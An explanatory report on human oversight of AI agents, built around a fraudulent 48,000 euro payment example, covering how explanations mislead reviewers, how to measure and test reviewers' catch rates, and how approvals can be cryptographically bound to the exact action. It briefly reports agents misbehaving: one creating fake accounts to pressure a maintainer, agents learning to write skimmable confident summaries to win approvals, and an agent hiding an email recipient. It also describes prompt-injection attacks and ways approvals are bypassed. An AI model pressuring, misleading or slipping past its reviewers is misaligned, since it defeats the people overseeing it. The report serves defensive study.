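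The kind of task probably accounts for much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text and find the faulty one. The medical students could not check an explanation against the patient's actual condition. The 48,000 euro payment is closer to the medical case, because the reviewer cannot tell from reading an explanation whether the supplier really changed banks. Explanations are likely to be more useful in cases such as when an agent has misread a clause in a contract that the reviewer has open, although even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

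### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to show the reviewer the case against the agent's answer as well as the case for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 people science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. The acceptance rates below are derived from the paper's results.

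| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Showing arguments on both sides was the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, although the groups were small. Reasoning traces increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by 2, which only weakly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. The stronger objection to traces is that they did not help people reject wrong answers, which is the reviewer's job. In the payment packet, the case against might read, "A criminal could have sent this letter, and nobody has called the supplier."

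Another common suggestion is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the agent's. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study all did this, but the explanations still misled them because they could revise their answers afterwards. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. This was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice in every dataset, and in almost all cases where the advice came with an explanation.

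If reviewers disagreed with the agent on 10% of payments and each disagreement went to a second person, the same 180 daily reviews would cover about 164 payments. The first reviewer also needs to decide without knowing the agent's choice, which is awkward when the request is to approve that choice. A screen could partly solve this by showing both account numbers, asking which one belongs to the supplier, and revealing the agent's answer only after the reviewer has recorded theirs.

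The reviewer also needs an easy way to say "I can't tell." In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no financial stake declined to answer 35% of the time when they worked alone, but only 1% when they saw AI advice. With money at stake, people who saw AI advice declined 7% of the time. In the case of the changed bank account, "I don't know" is the correct response until someone reaches the supplier. A "hold until confirmed" button as prominent as the approval button would at least make that response easy to give.

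Displays that make people think harder can slow them down without making their decisions more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared support that recommends an answer with support that helps people test hypotheses. People took 48.5 seconds per decision when testing hypotheses and 28.9 when given recommendations, with no significant difference in accuracy. However, the recommendations made people readier to say yes, an effect that the hypothesis-testing support avoided. If a 7-minute payment review lengthened in the same proportion, the three reviewers could check about 107 payments a day instead of 180.

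Linking each claim to its evidence looks more promising, provided the evidence is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two source documents were one click away on the same screen. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies with links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Explanations partly undid this benefit. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also had a written one.

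Participants who read the documents still used 36% of the AI's wrong verdicts, and the explanations made no significant difference to this. The researchers had also told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, whereas in the payment case the reviewer has to decide whether the document is reliable. A link from "supplier changed banks" to the forged letter would be accurate, and a reviewer who followed it would find what the agent had described.

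On long tasks, a person or program also has to choose which of the agent's many decisions to show the reviewer with links to their sources. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that organises an agent's record by what it was asked, what it did and what it reported, and links each item to its source. A monitoring model then uses the organised record to find decisions that the user should verify, such as deleting data that the user had wanted to keep. On records of real programming sessions, the method improved the detection of such decisions for seven of eight models, but none scored above 0.52 out of 1. The benchmark tested only the monitoring models, so it is still unclear how many more errors a human reviewer would catch with these links.

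### Sources the agent does not control

A reviewer with doubts may want to question the agent directly, and some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study asked for a chat window to do this. Questioning the agent is useful for finding a document or learning which searches it ran, but is a bad way to settle whether the agent is right. The D^3 Institute at Harvard points to research in which professionals tried to check a model's output and the model responded with arguments for accepting it.

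Agents can also pressure an approver from outside the conversation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), reports that an agent under test created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its code. A reviewer therefore needs some sources that the agent can neither write nor select, and a way to tell them apart from the rest of the packet.

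For the 48,000 euro payment, the signed contract is an independent source, and so is a phone call to the supplier on the number in that contract. Three emails urging the company to pay quickly don't count as independent sources, even if they appear to come from three people. The packet should mark which senders the company had dealt with before the bank details changed. The reviewer should still phone the supplier if all three senders are familiar, because a criminal may have taken over the supplier's email.

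## Measuring whether reviewers catch bad actions

A company can give its reviewers a good evidence packet and 7 minutes per payment and still not know how many frauds they stop. It can't work this out from the share of payments they reject, the easiest number to take from its log, without knowing how many payments were bad. Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 1,000 payments, or 3%. They may have caught every bad payment if there were only 30, but if there were 200, they caught at most 15% and let at least 170 through.

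Two other numbers separate these reviewers. The catch rate is the share of bad actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. The false-rejection rate is the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects. If b is the share of bad actions among those reviewed, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate, then

rejection rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f.

| Reviewer | Bad payments in 1,000 | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Rejected | Bad payments let through |
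|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| Careless | 200 | 15% | 0% | 30 | 170 |
| Rejects at random | 30 | 3% | 3% | 30 | 29 |

A company needs to measure both the share of bad actions a reviewer rejects and the share of good actions they wrongly reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad action. When bad actions are rare, most rejections can be mistakes even if the reviewer wrongly rejects few of the good actions. For example, if 2 payments in 1,000 are bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones will reject about 52 payments, about 50 of them good.

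Approval rates can also rise because review is getting worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a feedback loop in which developers train an agent on its reviewers' decisions. A tired reviewer's quick approvals count as successes, so the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which lead to more quick approvals.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often people caught a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

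The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers below are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
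| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the software check, about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both the check and a tester, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely above the 89.0% for the check alone.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Turan had assumed a similar decline for a simulated reviewer. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

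The article doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, they were more than four times as likely to reject the dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading. After 50 prompts, they rejected the dangerous command 5% of the time, which is close to the 3% we would expect if none of them were reading.

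Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product that contains the automated check. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The check's score has some outside support. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and found that the check missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The testers' 13.6% comes only from the original experiment.

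The testers were also not working on their own code. A programmer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the test could either understate or overstate how many dangerous commands programmers catch. Even if programmers protecting their own work caught three times as many as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, still less than half of what the check stopped.

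The result applies less well to the company's payment reviewers, whose whole job is reviewing and who have 7 minutes for each case. The prompts interrupted testers who were trying to finish something else. The result is better evidence about what would happen if the reviewers had to check all 2,000 payments in 38 seconds each.

Anthropic's data from real use suggest that many programmers avoid the prompts when they can. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and 62% had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. Users reject 3% of prompts and 39% of plans, but these figures don't measure how many of the dangerous actions they catch. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and rejected nothing else, 22% of commands would have to be dangerous for them to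 reject 3%. The true share is surely much lower, so users are probably rejecting mostly harmless commands that they did not want.

The comparison of flagged sessions is harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came from customers who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm means harm graded 7 or above out of 10, where 7 is roughly the level of deleting records from a live database, and the rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, so auto mode could still have the higher rate across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto-mode sessions, there would be 6.3 harmful flagged sessions in every 10,000 manual sessions and 9.6 in every 10,000 auto-mode sessions.

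### Confident reviewers and hidden defects

People can also miss errors after a serious attempt to find them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but broke a written requirement in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

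Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Asking reviewers how confident they are is therefore a poor way to find bad approvals.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Across all the hidden defects, participants checked beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of 71 cases, but they checked a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases and understood what it meant in 30. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 cases,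 and in two others by other routes.

So most participants checked something, but often the wrong thing. A payment reviewer who confirms that the 48,000 euro invoice matches the order has done a real check, but the invoice would match even if a criminal had written the letter about the new account. Calling the supplier is the equivalent of entering the refund.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to fixing the code after they caught the defect. They spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they did not. Software that measures attention by counting keystrokes could therefore misclassify careful reading as idleness.

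The researchers also tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch. Across the whole group, people who fixed a defect rested their eyes on fewer points per minute. But among the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, the pattern reversed. The heart and breathing measures did not reliably separate fixes from misses either. An employer would learn little about review quality by putting these sensors on its staff.

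The 39% is an average across tasks of very different difficulty. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Any catch rate therefore depends on which errors the researchers chose and who looked for them.

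Whether reviewers catch a defect also depends on what they have just experienced. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. One said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it suggests that a visible failure may not keep reviewers alert for long.

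### Professionals who often overruled a biased system

The Joint Research Centre experiment cited by the EDPS gives reason to doubt that reviewers who often overrule a system are protecting people from its errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither characteristic.

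Next, 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to employ or lend to. About a third chose alone, a third saw grades from the fair AI, and a third saw grades from the generic AI, with a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid them according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

With both AIs, the professionals picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in grades was large. The generic AI still changed who they chose. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, but those who saw the generic AI's grades favoured men and discriminated against Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the discrimination against Italians remained.

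Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low agreement as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time. They overruled the AI almost half the time, which someone reading a log of their decisions could mistake for vigilant oversight, but the overrides did not remove the AI's bias. In some cases, the professionals substituted their own preferences for the AI's.

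The experiment did not measure a catch rate, because no single choice was wrong. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so a reviewer who considers one pair at a time cannot see it. An organisation has to look for this kind of error in totals across many decisions.

American participants seem to have followed biased advice more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people in a University of Washington study screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the AI's racial bias even when that bias was moderate. People followed the AI to different degrees in the two studies, but in both, biased recommendations moved their decisions in the direction of the bias.

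In follow-up interviews, the European professionals said they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Planting cases in the review queue

The most direct way to estimate a catch rate is to put bad cases into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. The company could wait for real frauds instead, but if 2 in 1,000 escalated payments are bad, its reviewers will see only about 20 bad payments in 56 working days. Nobody will know about the ones they approved. A natural sample can also give a very imprecise estimate. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a typical sample of 100 contains two defects, and one miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage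 points.

Other industries already use planted cases to test their staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays, and how clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for the staff who review AI agents inside the companies that develop them. At Anthropic, those staff look at about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records that its monitoring software flags each week. Pistillo and colleagues found published tests of the monitoring software but no published tests of the human reviewers. The 1,053 testers stood in for ordinary users, not safety staff.

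*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests three sources of test cases: invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of past near misses. The right answer to an invented case is known from the start, but for a past case someone has to establish it first, with plenty of time and resources. The company then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

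Suppose the company plants 20 forged payments over a month and its reviewers stop 14. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but 20 cases leave a lot to chance. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true catch rate p that is reasonably compatible with the result, which for 14 out of 20 means every p that satisfies

|0.70 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20).

The square root is the typical size of the chance error in 20 cases, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The solutions run from about 48% to 85%, so the reviewers might be missing anywhere from one in seven of the frauds to half of them.

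This uncertainty affects which payments are worth reviewing. If 0.2% of payments are wrong, a review costs 20 euros and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong payments, review is worthwhile for payments above about 14,300 euros. That minimum falls to about 11,800 euros at a catch rate of 85% and rises to about 20,800 euros at 48%.

With 200 planted cases and 140 caught, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. But at 7 minutes each, 200 cases take 1,400 minutes, more than a full day's work for all three reviewers. Twenty cases take 140 minutes and can reveal a very low catch rate, but they can't confirm a very high one, since even 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 84%. They are also far too few to rank individual reviewers. A reviewer who stops 5 of 7 planted cases could have a true catch rate anywhere from 36% to 92%.

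The interval accounts only for chance, and a poor choice of test cases can cause a larger error. Suppose the reviewers caught all 10 of the planted duplicate invoices but only 4 of the 10 planted payments involving changed bank accounts. The total is still 14 out of 20. If 90% of real frauds involve changed accounts and the rest are duplicate invoices, the catch rate on real frauds would be 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%, below the entire interval. The company should therefore report results for each kind of fraud and weight them by how common each kind is.

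A test of reviewers should also include legitimate payments that look suspicious, such as those following a genuine change of bank account, because otherwise reviewers could score well by rejecting anything unusual. A decision to hold a payment should count as a catch only if the check that follows would expose the fraud. Calling the phone number on a forged letter, for example, would not expose it.

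A forged payment placed directly in the review queue tests only the reviewers, while one entered with the ordinary invoices also tests the rules that decide what to escalate. If those rules escalate 60% of bad payments and reviewers catch 70% of what they see, the company stops only 42%. Pistillo and colleagues favour the wider test and would also time the response. Timing matters because a reviewer who recognises a fraud after the money has gone is too late to stop it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

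### Other tests and their blind spots

Planted cases cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant, so a company also needs evidence from its real decisions.

| Test | What it can find | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Low catch rates on known kinds of error | Cases that are too easy or that reviewers recognise |
| Blind second review | Errors that only one of two reviewers notices | Evidence that neither reviewer can see |
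| Decision times | Reviews too short to be real | Requests left open, or time spent in the queue |
| Disagreement with the agent | Changes in how often and why reviewers overrule it | A better or worse agent, or overrides made for show |
| Outcome audits | Actual losses and wrongly blocked payments | Harm that nobody reports or that appears months later |

In a blind second review, another person decides a sample of cases again without seeing the first decision. The share of cases on which the two reviewers agree can be misleadingly high, because some agreement happens by chance. In Jarmak's example, which is about automated graders but applies equally to people, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of them. If they had passed items at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82. Kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible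 agreement above chance, which here gives (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. If both graders pass everything, they agree 100% of the time, but kappa is undefined because the agreement expected by chance is also 100%.

Two reviews of the same cases can also be used to estimate how many bad payments both reviewers missed. For example, if the first reviewer stops 12 bad payments and the second stops 10, including 8 of the first reviewer's 12, the second has caught two-thirds of the payments the first caught. If the two make mistakes independently, the second reviewer's 10 are also two-thirds of all the bad payments, which gives a total of 15. Together they stopped 14, so the estimate is that they both missed one.

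The assumption of independence failed badly in Anthropic's experiment. If the testers and the automated check count as the two reviewers, the same calculation estimates that there were about 978 dangerous commands and that 35 got past both. There were actually 1,053, and 110 got past both, because testers were less likely to stop the commands that the check missed.

Decision times are better for identifying bad reviews than for confirming good ones. A reviewer who approves a payment in four seconds can't have called the supplier, but a long decision time may mean only that the request stayed open. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work is more complex. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. For payments, the company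 could record whether reviewers opened the contract and whether they phoned the supplier.

A longer time between proposal and review doesn't necessarily mean a more careful review, because it can include time spent waiting. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Yu and colleagues think the changes waited longer in the queue and then got less attention.

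The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals with fewer comments. The researchers did not measure code quality directly. They found that approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, and that approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects. Both findings suggest habit, but neither rules out justified trust. Planting defects could have distinguished the two, because a reviewer with justified trust should still catch them.

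Override records are most useful when they include the reviewer's reasons. In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI systems, the ICO expects organisations to record when and why a reviewer overrules the AI. A manager can check a reason such as "Supplier denies changing banks". If managers set a target for overrides, though, reviewers can meet it by rejecting a few harmless payments each week.

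Outcome audits come closest to measuring what the company cares about, because they follow approved payments until a supplier complains or an auditor finds a loss. However, they take months and miss duplicate payments that the recipient keeps without telling anyone. The company should also check whether each rejected payment was good. This gives a false-rejection rate from real cases and takes little work, because the company rejects few payments.

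### Side effects of testing reviewers

Planting a test case means deceiving an employee, if only briefly. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that test cases exist, what the company will do with the results and who will see them, but not which cases are tests. But as Pistillo and colleagues note, people behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted cases probably overstate the real catch rate. If the warning also makes reviewers more careful with real payments, that is a benefit, but the results then become a worse guide to how reviewers would perform without the tests.

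A test case must not cause the harm it imitates. Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, but the paying company would need to cancel any planted payment that a reviewer approved. It would also need to keep a protected list of the planted cases, so that auditors can later remove them from the records, and keep those cases out of any data used to train the agent. It should also warn any supplier whose name it uses, because a conscientious reviewer will phone that supplier about the invented fraud.

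Testing too often can also cause problems. If one fraud is planted each day and a real one arrives about every three days, nearly three-quarters of the frauds in the queue will be fake. Reviewers might start to treat a real criminal's letter as another exercise, rejecting the payment but not warning colleagues or the police. Each test also delays a real case by 7 minutes, which is a minor nuisance for a supplier but could be serious for a patient waiting for an insurer's decision.

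The ICO lists a harsher option, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives deliberately misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI, to make sure that their input is meaningful. This could be a useful test of reviewers' independence if the applicants are invented, but in a real person's case it could lead a reviewer to abandon a correct decision.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and a manager can later use the data to judge or dismiss people. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to optimise it. Reviewers whose pay depends on how they do on planted cases will learn what those cases look like. The paper suggests responding to a missed case with a break, a change of task or more training.

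Before blaming a reviewer for a miss, the company should check what was on the screen. Jarmak warns that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence. If all three reviewers miss the same forged account, the most likely cause is a problem that affected all of them, such as a packet without the old account number. The company could test this by correcting the packet and planting a similar case the following month.

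## Tying the approval to the action that runs

Suppose the reviewer of the 48,000 euro payment calls the supplier on the phone number in the contract and learns that the supplier never changed banks. The reviewer restores the old account number and approves the payment. If the software then uses the agent's original request, which still contains the new account number, the money goes to the criminal. The log would contain a correct decision, but the software would have made a different payment from the one the reviewer approved. Effect binding prevents this by making an approval valid only for the exact action the reviewer approved.

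### How a careful approval can miss

In many systems the agent writes the text that the reviewer reads. An agent misled by a forged document may describe the payment its user wanted while requesting a different one. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models act as automated approvers for an agent's request to email a report. The agent had added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description, which left out the recipient, and all 15 refused it when they saw the email's actual details. Showing the real values is not always enough, because a screen can cut off a long value or display two different payees under the same name.

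An approval can also cover more than the reviewer saw. Some systems apply a "yes" to the whole run or session, so approving one payment also permits the next. Others offer an "allow similar" button, and the software determines what counts as similar.

The action can also change after the review. Someone with access to a paused run might replace the account number before it resumes. The approved item can also stay the same while something it depends on changes, a problem that *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examines in software projects. For example, a reviewer might approve the command "pay everyone on Friday's list", and the command would look the same after someone added a name to the list. The remedy is to take a snapshot of everything the approval covers and run the command from that snapshot. A changed list then needs a new approval.

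### The precedent in European payment rules

European banks have had to tie a customer's approval to a specific payment for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) generally requires customers to confirm an online payment with at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone, which together produce a code that authorises the payment. Article 5 requires "dynamic linking", which means the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, accept the code only for that amount and payee, and invalidate it if either changes. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering. Each code works only once, and the bank must block the customer, at least temporarily, after no more than five failed attempts in a row.

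The rule has gaps that a company should not copy. For a batch of payments, the code has to match only the total and the list of payees. Read literally, the rule would let someone move 10,000 euros from one supplier in the batch to another without invalidating the code. A company that approves 12 invoices together should bind each amount to its own account. The regulation also doesn't specify how the code must identify the payee. According to *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, an answer from the European Banking Authority, the code may include only part of the account number, or none of it, as long as changing the payee still invalidates the code.

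The paying company's bank may not have to use dynamic linking, because regulators can exempt dedicated corporate payment systems that are at least as secure. The EU is replacing the directive behind the regulation. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December and most of the new provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

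Kodathala and colleagues turn the same two ideas, independence and linking, into a test for agents. Under their test, an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat window fails on independence, and a one-time code sent to the reviewer's phone fails on linking if the code would work for any payment.

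### One payment through a gateway

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU) to try out a defence. Every consequential action must pass through its central part, a gateway that runs as a separate program out of the agent's reach. Suppose the reviewer rejects the payment to the new account, and the agent then proposes paying the 48,000 euros to the old one.

The gateway first rewrites the agent's request in a standard form, because "48000" and "48,000.00" are the same amount but produce different hashes. Each tool has a fixed list of fields, and the gateway rejects a request with an unknown field or two amounts. The standard form includes the tool, amount, account, session and expiry time, but not the agent's explanation.

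Next, the gateway checks its rules, which can allow the payment, refuse it or require approval. If the payment needs approval, the gateway stores the standard form, computes its hash and gives the agent only a reference number, so the agent never handles the approval request.

The reviewer opens the request on their own phone. The gateway generates the card they see from the stored payment, so the agent cannot leave anything out. The card's title names every recipient. The card marks hidden characters and shortened values with a warning, and it shows any field names the agent chose in a separate section so the reviewer cannot mistake them for the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation is in a closed box marked as untrusted.

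If the reviewer approves, the phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device and that the reviewer unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. The value it signs is

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g),

where H is the hash function, the tag is a fixed label marking the value as an approval, h is the hash of the payment, id is the reference number and n is a random number that the gateway uses only once. The last item, g, is the hash of any standing approval that the reviewer grants at the same time, and is otherwise empty. Any change to the payment changes h and therefore c, so the signature no longer fits. Including id and n means that nobody can use the signature for another request, even one for an identical payment.

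The gateway checks the signature with the reviewer's public key. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and makes the payment from its own stored copy of the details. If the agent resends the details and they differ from that copy, the payment doesn't run. The gateway also rejects approvals that have already been used or have expired. These checks add only a few milliseconds of computing, so the main burden is the reviewer's time.

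The phone's passkey hardware does not display what it signs, so the reviewer relies on the approval page to show the right payment. A corrupted page could show one payment and have the phone sign another.

### What ten agent runtimes do by default

Kodathala and colleagues break their test down into seven properties. For the supplier payment, they come to this:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
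| Independence from the agent | The agent cannot give, forge or intercept the approval |
| Effect binding | Only 48,000 euros to the approved account can go out |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires, and pays the supplier once |
| Trusted display | Trusted software builds the card from the payment, and different payments look different |
| Verifiable signature | An outsider with the public key can check that the reviewer's device signed |
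| Limited scope | A standing approval covers only what the reviewer agreed to leave open |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot get a "yes" by asking again and again |

They then examined ten agent runtimes, the software that developers use to build and run agents. They ran nine of them with a stand-in for the language model, so that the results depended only on the runtime, and read the code of the tenth. They tested two separate approval features in two of the runtimes, and one runtime had no approval feature.

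Effect binding, which ties an approval to the action that runs, was measurable in eight cases, of which three passed, one passed in part and four failed. In the failures, whoever resumed a paused run, or other code involved in it, could change what ran after the approval. LangChain's LangGraph runs whatever details are in the saved run when it resumes. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the approval to one exact call and rejects a run whose details have changed. Five features limited each approval to a single use, but only until someone restored the run to an earlier saved state, after which the same approval worked again. A company that restored a saved run after a crash could therefore pay an invoice twice, even with no attacker involved.

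The researchers could test seven runtimes for limits on repeated approval requests, and none had any. In five, a single turn of the model raised 20 requests. By the researchers' reading, no runtime produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. The next section covers such approvals.

These results describe default behaviour, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. New releases may close others, although a known flaw in a runtime called Agno could still be exploited in a later version than the original warning covered. The researchers did not audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, which many programmers use.

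Two designs made specifically for approvals did better. Google's Agent Payments Protocol rejected every attempt to disguise the amount or redirect a payment to a payee the signed authorisation did not allow, and a toolkit from Microsoft refused actions that had changed after approval. Both had other weaknesses. The sample screen for Google's protocol could make two payees look the same. The protocol also enforces a total budget only if the developer keeps track of past payments; otherwise, two payments that are each under the budget can together exceed it and both go through. Microsoft's toolkit accepted 50 waiting requests at once and left any limit to the developer. Working examples of effect binding therefore exist, but a developer who adds a pause to an ordinary agent may not get it.

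### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU's protocol with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or finds an attack that breaks it. In their model, the agent can request any action, read every reply and signature, and send the gateway any message, over an unlimited number of sessions.

Tamarin proved that one approval never leads to more than one execution. It also proved that when an action runs, the reviewer approved exactly that action beforehand, but this result depends on three hypotheses:

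- The reviewer decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the reviewer can register the first key in their name.
- The approval page shows the payment that the phone is about to sign.

When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first, for instance, the agent can describe a small payment to a friend, and a reviewer who relies on the agent's description approves a large one to a stranger. The signature is still valid because the phone signed the large payment. If a reviewer has no registered key and the system lets the agent register one, the agent can approve its own payments in that reviewer's name.

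A company can enforce the rule on keys with a sound registration process, and it can protect the approval page like any other critical software. It has much less control over whether people read the card. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command that the prompt displayed, so an accurate card alone would not have helped them.

### Tests with simulated approvers

In most of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, simulated approvers made the decisions, with error rates the researchers chose. Language models made the decisions in the rest, and no human subjects took part. The results can show what a display allows people to notice, but not how often they would notice it.

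Effect binding gave the clearest result. Four kinds of attack worked every time when an approval covered a whole session, but never against ASU: changing the details after approval, using an approval twice, extending a standing approval to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link.

The researchers tested the display on 609 pairings of an ordinary task with an attack from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. In each, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action, and the approver compared what it saw with the task. When the agent wrote the card, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU's card, 3% did, all of them actions that the rules allowed without approval, so the approver stopped every misdescribed action that reached it. But this approver compared every detail perfectly, so its result is an upper limit on how well a person could do.

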